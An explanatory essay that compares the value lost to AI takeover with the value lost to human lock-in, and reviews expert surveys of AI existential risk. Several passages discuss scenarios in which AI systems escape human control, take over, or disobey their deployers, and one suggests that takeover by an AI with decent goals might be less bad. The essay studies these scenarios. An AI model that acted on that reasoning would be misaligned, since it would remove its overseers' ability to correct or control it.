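Even if people prevent an AI takeover, a small group might use obedient AI to take over the world. Davidson (2025) compares the two outcomes in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he labels a rough research note. He leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad.

Davidson first compares how people and AI systems learn to behave. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people still benefit from both when nobody is watching. Developers can reward AI systems for kindness and honesty on an enormous scale and monitor them far more closely than any parent monitors a child. He found the AI systems of the time more patient, honest and selfless than most people, so he expects a typical AI to meet human moral standards better than a typical human does.

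A typical AI might never seize power, so the right comparison is between the AI systems that would and the people who would. Suppose 80% of possible AI systems would produce a future worth 0.60 and the other 20% would produce one worth 0.02, while for people, with the same split, the figures are 0.40 and 0.15. The AI systems average 0.48 and the people 0.35. But if only the worst fifth of each group ever seizes power, an AI takeover produces a future worth 0.02 and a human takeover produces one worth 0.15. The order reverses because AI values are more uncertain, so the worst AI systems are much worse than the worst people.

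Davidson doesn't think selection works quite like that for AI. A takeover mainly shows that developers failed to make a system corrigible, meaning willing to accept human correction and control. They may still have given it decent goals. If half of the AI systems that seized power had good values, their average in this example would be 0.31. Davidson thinks selection could be stronger for people, because those who seize power are likely to be unusually narcissistic, manipulative or callous.

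He adds that people are more likely than AI systems to act from revenge or sadism and to make huge mistakes when dealing with threats or commitments. But a ruler with unlimited wealth and no rivals might have less reason to hurt anyone, and could avoid many mistakes by following AI advice.

The weakest part of Davidson's case is the inference from the AI systems of early 2025 to ones that could take over. He himself expects future developers to train AI much more on automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness. Such systems might care about efficiency or finishing on time, and might waste much of the future on goals with no value to anyone. He suggests that developers could train a programming AI in a virtual company with colleagues and customers, so that it also learns to treat people well.

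One commenter on an earlier version of Davidson's note accepts his conclusion if developers keep to the older kind of training, but expects heavy use of rewards for results to make alignment much harder. Another points out that AI systems often learn a different goal from the one their trainers intended. For example, a system meant to identify tumours in photographs learned to identify rulers. People can understand that mistake, but the commenter suspects that more complex systems will make mistakes that are less human and harder to recognise.

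Experiments with older models gave mixed results. In one that a commenter cites, GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people, in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other. In another game repeated over generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate, but groups of GPT-4o agents ended up betraying one another. As the commenter notes, the models had nothing to gain or lose, so the results are weak evidence of how a system would act with the whole world at stake.

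The commenters also disagree about extinction. One thinks AI is much more likely than a human ruler to kill everyone, since rulers want other people's love, admiration or fear. Another replies that past tyrants needed followers, and that a tyrant who could replace people with more agreeable AI companions might kill over 95% of the population. The first answers that even a few survivors leave some hope of a better world later. Whether that hope is realistic depends on how permanent the tyrant's rule is.

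Human takeover and AI takeover are also not always distinct. A human ruler would depend on AI for information, decisions and enforcement, and might become little more than a figurehead. An AI that took over would begin inside a human organisation, with goals that people had tried to shape.

### What takes takeover's place

A commenter on Davidson's earlier version argues that the useful comparison is between the average world where people control advanced AI and the average world where AI is in control. Another commenter narrows this to borderline cases, where people either barely solve alignment or narrowly fail to. An AI that only just escapes control may keep more human values than a typical unaligned one, so preventing its takeover may gain less value.

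In the worked example, preventing takeover releases 25 percentage points of probability, and the benefit depends on which outcome receives them.

| What replaces AI takeover | New expected value | Change from 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.32 | −0.01 |
| Mediocre human lock-in | 0.37 | +0.04 |
| The other three outcomes, in proportion | 0.427 | +0.097 |
| Well-governed future | 0.52 | +0.19 |

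The second row is 0.25 × (0.20 − 0.04), and the last is 0.25 × (0.80 − 0.04). The third row is the figure given earlier for the default course without takeover. Preventing takeover is almost five times as valuable if people then govern AI well as if they fall into the mediocre lock-in.

The proportional figure is convenient when nobody knows how takeover would be prevented, but real policies rarely spread the released probability proportionally across the other outcomes. Suppose a government eliminates the risk of AI takeover by taking control of every AI laboratory, then keeps its new powers, so the released probability all goes to the mediocre lock-in. The gain is 0.04. If the policy also moves probability from the well-governed future to the lock-in, each percentage point moved reduces the gain by 0.006, so moving about 7 points cancels it.

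A technical method for making AI obedient has a similar weakness. Much of the probability it removes from AI takeover may shift to the well-governed future if obedient AI mostly serves legitimate governments with working courts and elections, but little will if it mostly serves whoever seizes the laboratories. Two researchers could therefore agree on how well the method works and how much risk it removes, yet disagree by a factor of five about its value.

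### Losses that don't add up

Researchers often divide the future's lost value among causes, attributing one part to AI takeover and another to human lock-in. These parts may not add up to the total. With proportional replacement, removing each cause alone and then both together gives the following results.

| Outcome removed | New expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 0.427 | 0.097 |
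| Mediocre human lock-in | 0.417 | 0.087 |
| Both | 0.686 | 0.356 |

The gains from removing takeover and the mediocre lock-in separately add up to 0.183, about half the gain from removing both. If only takeover is removed, more than half of its probability goes to the lock-in, which is also a poor future. If only the lock-in is removed, over 40% of its probability goes to takeover. Most of the probability reaches the well-governed future only when both are removed.

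As a result, preventing takeover is worth 0.097 if the risk of lock-in remains and 0.269 if that risk is already gone. A team working on alignment and a team working to prevent dictatorship therefore make each other's work more valuable. If each team claimed the gain from removing its own problem after the other had been removed, their claims would add up to 0.528, far more than the value lost to the two problems together.

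One way to divide the joint gain is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each project's contribution over the two possible orders. Takeover gets the average of 0.097 and 0.269, or 0.183. The lock-in gets the average of 0.087 and 0.259, or 0.173. These shares of credit add up to 0.356, but they don't predict what either project would achieve alone.

The losses also add up if we always replace a bad outcome with the same future. Tom, who compares every outcome with the well-governed future, would count takeover as a loss of 0.25 × 0.76 = 0.19, the mediocre lock-in as 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 and extinction as 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. These sum to 0.47, the gap between the default course and the well-governed future. By his count, lock-in is the largest problem, although removing takeover gains more if its probability is spread over the remaining outcomes in proportion to their own probabilities.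 His figures are right for a project that replaces each disaster with the well-governed future, but not for one that removes a single danger and leaves people to face the others.

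## What surveys and published estimates have measured

Calculating the loss from AI takeover requires a probability of takeover, which many people take from a survey of experts. But survey questions cover many different events and rarely cover how much value would be lost. Someone who accepted every number in the worked example and attributed all of the extinction risk to AI could truthfully give any of these answers.

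| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is human extinction? | 5% |
| How likely is extinction or AI takeover? | 30% |
| How likely is a future less than half as good as the well-governed one? | 70% |
| How much expected value do we lose, compared with the optimal human policy? | 53% |

A newspaper could report any of the four as "the risk from AI". Before using a published figure, we have to know which event it covers, which future the researchers compared that event with, and whether the figure is a probability or an expected loss.

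### Bensinger's survey and its baseline

Bensinger's (2021) survey, reported in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, stated its baseline more explicitly than most. He sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI at organisations such as OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and his own employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Forty-four of them (about 38%) replied.

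Both questions asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been", but they named different causes.

| Cause of the loss | Mean answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity does too little technical AI safety research | About 30% | 20% |
| AI systems don't do what the people deploying them wanted or intended | About 40% | 30% |

These are probabilities of a large loss, not shares of the future's value. They can't be added together because they overlap, since too little research is one of the main reasons an AI system might fail to do what people intended.

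For the research question, Bensinger explained what "could have been" meant. He asked respondents to imagine a world as similar to ours as possible, except that civilisation makes a huge effort on technical safety. He suggested picturing a technology that runs copies of human brains on computers and changes nothing else about the world. It would let 10,000 top researchers work together for 200 subjective years, or two million researcher-years in total, well before anyone builds AGI.

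He explicitly rejected a higher baseline, in which God hands humanity the "Optimal, Inhumanly Perfect Program". Almost any future could look drastically worse by comparison, even one that followed centuries of excellent research. He allowed respondents to treat the two baselines alike if they thought the practical result would be the same.

As a baseline, the imagined safety effort is more demanding than the default course but less demanding than the optimal human policy. It assumes that researchers do far better than expected, while voters, companies and would-be dictators behave as they otherwise would. A permanent dictatorship enforced by obedient AI, for example, would fall far short of the optimal policy, but more safety research might not prevent it.

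Suppose the effort would cut the probability of takeover in the worked example from 25% to 5%. Someone who believed this would answer 20% to the research question, since that is the chance that the research would have prevented a takeover. The expected loss from not making the effort could be much smaller or larger than 20%, depending on which outcome replaces takeover. If the 20 percentage points went to the mediocre human lock-in, the baseline would be worth 0.362 and the default course would be 9% below it. If they went to the well-governed future, the baseline would be worth 0.482 and the loss would be 32%.

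### Which worlds the respondents compared

Despite the instructions, respondents compared different worlds. Many left comments, and some of the comments explain the numbers.

| Answers (research, intentions) | What the respondent had in mind |
|---|---|
| 10%, 5% | A research effort large enough that it might also fix failures of coordination, including those that lead to nuclear war |
| 15%, 30% | Researchers who hand a blueprint to the people building AGI, who might not follow it |
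| 50%, 70% | Alignment research that goes much better than expected, but not an ideal effort |
| 60%, 80% | On the second question, a world where AI systems somehow do what their deployers want |
| 10%, 50% | On the second question, failures that include never developing AI advanced enough to reach a near-best future |

The respondent in the second row would have doubled their answer to the first question, to about 30%, if the 10,000 researchers had built the AGI themselves. The respondent in the last row thought a narrower reading of the second question might lower their answer from 50% to 15%. A third person answered 56% but would have said 38% if the question was meant literally, because the people deploying an AI may have bad intentions and the future could be better if the AI disobeyed them. Each of these changes is larger than the gap of about ten points between the two means, and none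 reflects a different prediction about AI.

Another respondent doubted that the imagined world could be like ours in every other way. A civilisation willing to halt everything for a huge research project would also be willing to accept slower or less competitive AI systems, which might remove most of the risk even without the research. Part of the apparent benefit of the research would then come from the civilisation being more patient than ours.

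Bensinger urged caution about the results, since people's views may have affected whether they replied. In 2017 he had wrongly predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give a claim like his research question a probability above 10%. Of the 19 respondents who named one of those organisations and did technical or strategy research, only 11 (58%) gave it a probability that high. One commenter ranked the survey's results about fourth highest among some fifteen published estimates, and was surprised that the results from 44 people weren't nearer the middle.

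### Asking for the share of value lost

In the online discussion of the survey, another reader objected that "drastically less" could mean almost anything. The reader would have preferred a stated threshold, or a different question asking what fraction of the future's value we should expect to lose.

Bensinger would count a loss of 10% as an existential catastrophe, while Ord's definition requires that very little of our potential remain. The survey gave respondents no threshold, so they could have used either standard. Bensinger said he had left the term vague because many AI disasters would destroy nearly everything, and if the loss is 98%, it hardly matters whether the threshold is 50% or 80%. He agreed that a number would have made expected value easier to calculate.

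The objection is sound. If one researcher sees a 20% chance of losing 98% of the future's value and another sees a 20% chance of losing 55%, they give Bensinger the same answer, but their expected losses are about 20% and 11%. Someone certain that we will lose exactly 20% would answer zero when asked about any larger loss, although their expected loss is about the same as the first researcher's.

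But the reader's question is ambiguous too, because the average share of value lost can differ from the percentage fall in average value. Suppose there is an even chance that people would govern AI well without any special safety effort, for a future worth 0.80. Otherwise AI takes over, leaving a future worth 0.04, where the effort would have led only to a mediocre lock-in worth 0.20. The share lost is zero in the first case and 80% in the second, so the average share lost is 40%. But the average value falls from 0.50 to 0.42, a loss of only 16%. The loss formula uses the 16% figure. The 40% figure is higher because it counts losing a share of a poor future as much as losing the same share of a good one.

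### The AI Impacts surveys

The longest series of figures comes from the research group AI Impacts, which surveys people who publish on machine learning. Its *FAQ* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The results of the 2024 round appeared only in September 2026.

In 2022 the group asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. The term means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) gives these averages:

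| Long-run impact | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as rapid growth in human flourishing | 24% |
| More good than bad | 26% |
| Roughly neutral | 18% |
| More bad than good | 17% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 14% |

The median answer for the worst category was 5%, but the average was 14% because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. The share who put at least 50% on that category rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022.

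The question has no explicit baseline. "Impact" suggests a comparison with a world that never builds such machines, but a respondent could just as easily have compared the future with the present. In the example about a permanent ban, the mediocre lock-in was slightly worse than never building AI, so it would be more bad than good by the first comparison. It might be good compared with the present, since most of its people lead tolerable lives.

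We also cannot convert the categories into shares of the best feasible future. "Rapid growth in human flourishing" could describe the common-sense utopia, which was worth 0.8 on some moral views and 0.0001 on another. A researcher could assign 100% probability to "extremely good" and still agree with MacAskill that futures in which we survive will be less than 10% as good as they could be.

Because "extremely bad" might include disasters much smaller than extinction, AI Impacts added more specific questions in 2022. In the general version, respondents estimate the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They need no baseline for this, because they only judge whether the event happens. The wording covers most AI takeovers but probably not a permanent human dictatorship.

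Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the 2023 round, with 2,778 researchers, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Only some of the researchers were asked the general question, and their 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. According to the abstract, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

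In December 2024, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers to the fourth round of its survey. About 10% responded, and 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10% for the general question. The survey team warned that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the journals and conferences where the team found people to invite.

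Between the two rounds, the median doubled, while the mean rose by only about two points. The doubling overstates how much opinion moved. Across three wordings of the question in the fourth round, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, so the median would have been below 10% if that share had been a few points lower. The mean is a better guide, though a few very high answers can raise it.

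Even a perfect average of expert opinion would give only the probability of the event, and the expected loss also depends on how much the future would be worth with and without it. If the probability is 18.3% and, as in the worked example, the event leaves a future worth 0.04 when humans would otherwise have achieved 0.457, the risk lowers expected value by 17%. If humans would otherwise have achieved only 0.10, it lowers expected value by 11%.

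Small changes to the question or the audience can also change the answers a great deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard University, using an adapted version of the general question. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk, which probably explains much of the difference from 16.2%. But the organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" in brackets, which they list as a possible cause. A person who expects governments to step in could give a low probability for the original question and a high one for the adapted version.

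### What kind of catastrophe

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020 to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had already occurred, and to say which scenario was most likely to have caused it. Of the 135 researchers, 75 replied.

Three of the survey's five scenarios involved AI systems with the wrong goals: a single hostile superintelligence, many systems that seek influence and then slip out of control, and systems that pursue easily measured targets instead of what people care about. The other two were a war made worse by AI and the deliberate misuse of AI. The median probability for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Respondents' median total for the three scenarios with misaligned systems was 50%.

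So even these researchers thought that about half of AI's existential risk might come from something other than misaligned AI. That matters to anyone who uses a general figure for AI risk to decide how much to spend on alignment. For example, if the chance of an AI existential catastrophe is 20% and misaligned systems account for half of it, the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned systems is 10%.

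The 20% can't come from the survey, which also doesn't measure how much value each scenario would destroy. Losing "some influence over the future" to AI systems with easily measured goals could be far less harmful than the superintelligence scenario, but the survey counts both equally. Respondents' median self-rated confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. When a reader used the results to compare the importance of different fields of research, one of the survey's authors replied that the scenarios overlap and that a single field could reduce the risk of several. For instance, better cooperation between countries might prevent both wars and hasty deployments of unsafe AI.

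### Catastrophes that forecasters can check

The Forecasting Research Institute prefers to ask about events that a neutral judge could later confirm. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the institute's attempt to find out why the two groups disagreed so strongly about the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100.

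The institute counted either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" as an existential catastrophe. It defined a collapse as a period of at least a million years, beginning before 2100, in which the world economy produced less than $1 trillion a year or the human population stayed below one million. The sceptics' median probability of such a catastrophe was 0.12%.

The institute's definition excludes much of what the term usually covers. It excludes the mediocre lock-in, in which people and the economy survive, and the violent takeover described earlier, whose survivors could still have an enormous population and economy. A critic in the online discussion expected most AI takeovers to bring rapid economic growth and leave some humans alive. He estimated that the definition captured only about a quarter of the existential risk he expected from AI. If he had put the total risk at 40%, his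 answer under the institute's definition would have been 10%.

A member of the project replied that the team had wanted a definition closer to Ord's but couldn't find a satisfactory test for an unrecoverable dystopia or the destruction of humanity's potential. Its advisers from the concerned side had thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk. As a check, the team asked for the probability that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. The groups remained far apart, so the definition of collapse can't have caused most of their disagreement. But this doesn't answer the critic's objection, because a takeover that kills few people would meet neither the definition of collapse nor the 60% threshold.

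The team tried to measure expectations of takeover more directly by asking when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The median answers were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. But displacement could also mean people willingly deferring to AI advisers that served them well. The dates show that the groups expected very different speeds of change, but they do not measure how much value either group expected AI to destroy.

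### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its spring 2026 round included a question on the probability of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the round, and Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article (2026) gives the median probabilities.

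| Deadline | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 2050 | 2% | 0.88% |
| 2100 | 5% | 2.4% |

When forecasters assumed rapid progress in AI, both groups' probabilities roughly doubled. The unconditional figures therefore average over fast and slow versions of the default course. For someone deciding whether to slow AI down, the conditional figures are the better ones to compare, because that decision would change the speed of progress.

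These events are easy to verify but only loosely related to the value of the distant future. The population could recover from a 10% loss within a few generations, while the comfortable loss of control described earlier wouldn't count because it kills nobody.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has an even lower threshold for catastrophe but a clearer pair of baselines. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks under two assumptions, that the world carries on with business as usual and that it adopts pragmatic mitigations. They judged that 18 of the risks had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual, and that five did with mitigations. Such outcomes included, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

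Comparing the same risks under two policies is a good way to measure what the policies achieve. The counts are crude, because a risk that falls from 11% to 9% drops off the list, while one that falls from 90% to 11% stays on it. Concentration of power was among the five risks that remained. This is some evidence that experts don't expect ordinary safety measures to prevent the kind of event that could lead to a human lock-in, though the concentration doesn't have to be permanent to meet the threshold.

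Individual researchers have given much higher figures, often without defining them as precisely. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The newspaper's summary changed "within the next decade" to "this decade", which makes the deadline about six years earlier. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. His figure comes from a series of interviews whose makers admit that their sample isn't representative.

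Paul Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as quoted in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Readers might take "meaningful" to mean 2% or 30%. He is also describing loss of control rather than extinction, so the value lost would depend on what the AI systems did afterwards.

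Some polls report the share of researchers who hold a view, rather than the probability of an outcome. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, covers an October 2026 poll in which 9.7% of 103 researchers expected AI to have an extremely negative long-term effect. That share could stay the same even if every researcher became twice as worried. Portfolio reports that in the fourth AI Impacts survey, roughly 70% of researchers thought authoritarian control of populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. These shares suggest that many researchers take human misuse of AI very seriously, but they can't show that misuse would reduce the future's value more than an AI takeover would.

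### Which figures can be compared

In the table, "none" means that respondents could judge whether the event had happened without imagining another future.

| Source | Event | Baseline | Quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, research question | Future drastically worse because of too little safety research | Huge safety effort | Probability | Mean about 30%, median 20% |
| Bensinger, intentions question | Future drastically worse because AI doesn't do what deployers intended | Not specified | Probability | Mean about 40%, median 30% |
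| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett | Each of five scenarios | None, but assumes an AI existential catastrophe | Conditional probability | Medians 10% to 12.5% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Extremely bad long-run impact | Not specified | Probability | Mean 14%, median 5% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Probability | Mean 16.2%, median 5% |
| Fourth AI Impacts survey, in Portfolio | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Probability | Mean 18.3%, median 10% |
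| Forecasting Research Institute, 2023 | Over 60% of humans die within five years, before 2100 | None | Probability | Medians 32% (concerned) and 1% (sceptics) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, in Insider.gr | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | None | Probability | Medians 5% (experts) and 2.4% (superforecasters) |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Catastrophic outcomes by 2030 | Business as usual, or mitigations | Number of risks above 10% | 18 and 5 of 24 |
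| Hubinger, in the Los Angeles Times | Extinction from AI within a decade | None | Probability | Above 10% |

The 2023 and 2024 AI Impacts results are the most comparable, since the question and the kind of respondent were the same. The two groups in each Forecasting Research Institute study can also be compared with each other. An earlier tournament asked for the chance that, by 2100, AI would kill more than 10% of humans within a five-year period. Superforecasters gave a median of 2.13%, close to the 2.4% in the institute's 2026 study, while domain experts gave 12%, compared with 5% in 2026. The experts were different people, so the fall doesn't show that anyone became less worried.

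Estimates for different events can sometimes be compared if one event implies the other. If AI kills everyone within a decade, it has also killed more than 10% of people by 2050. Hubinger's probability for the second event must therefore also be above 10%, at least five times the expert panel's median of 2%. The panel's figures can't be compared with the AI Impacts results in this way, because AI could permanently disempower humanity without killing many people.

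Bensinger's results are harder to compare with the rest because his event is defined relative to an imagined world. His 20% for too little research and the 10% for extinction or disempowerment in the fourth AI Impacts survey could come from people with identical beliefs. MacAskill's illustrative 80% chance of surviving the century isn't comparable to either figure, since the remaining 20% includes near-total losses from causes other than AI. None of the entries in the table is an expected loss, and calculating one requires estimates of the future's value with and without the event.
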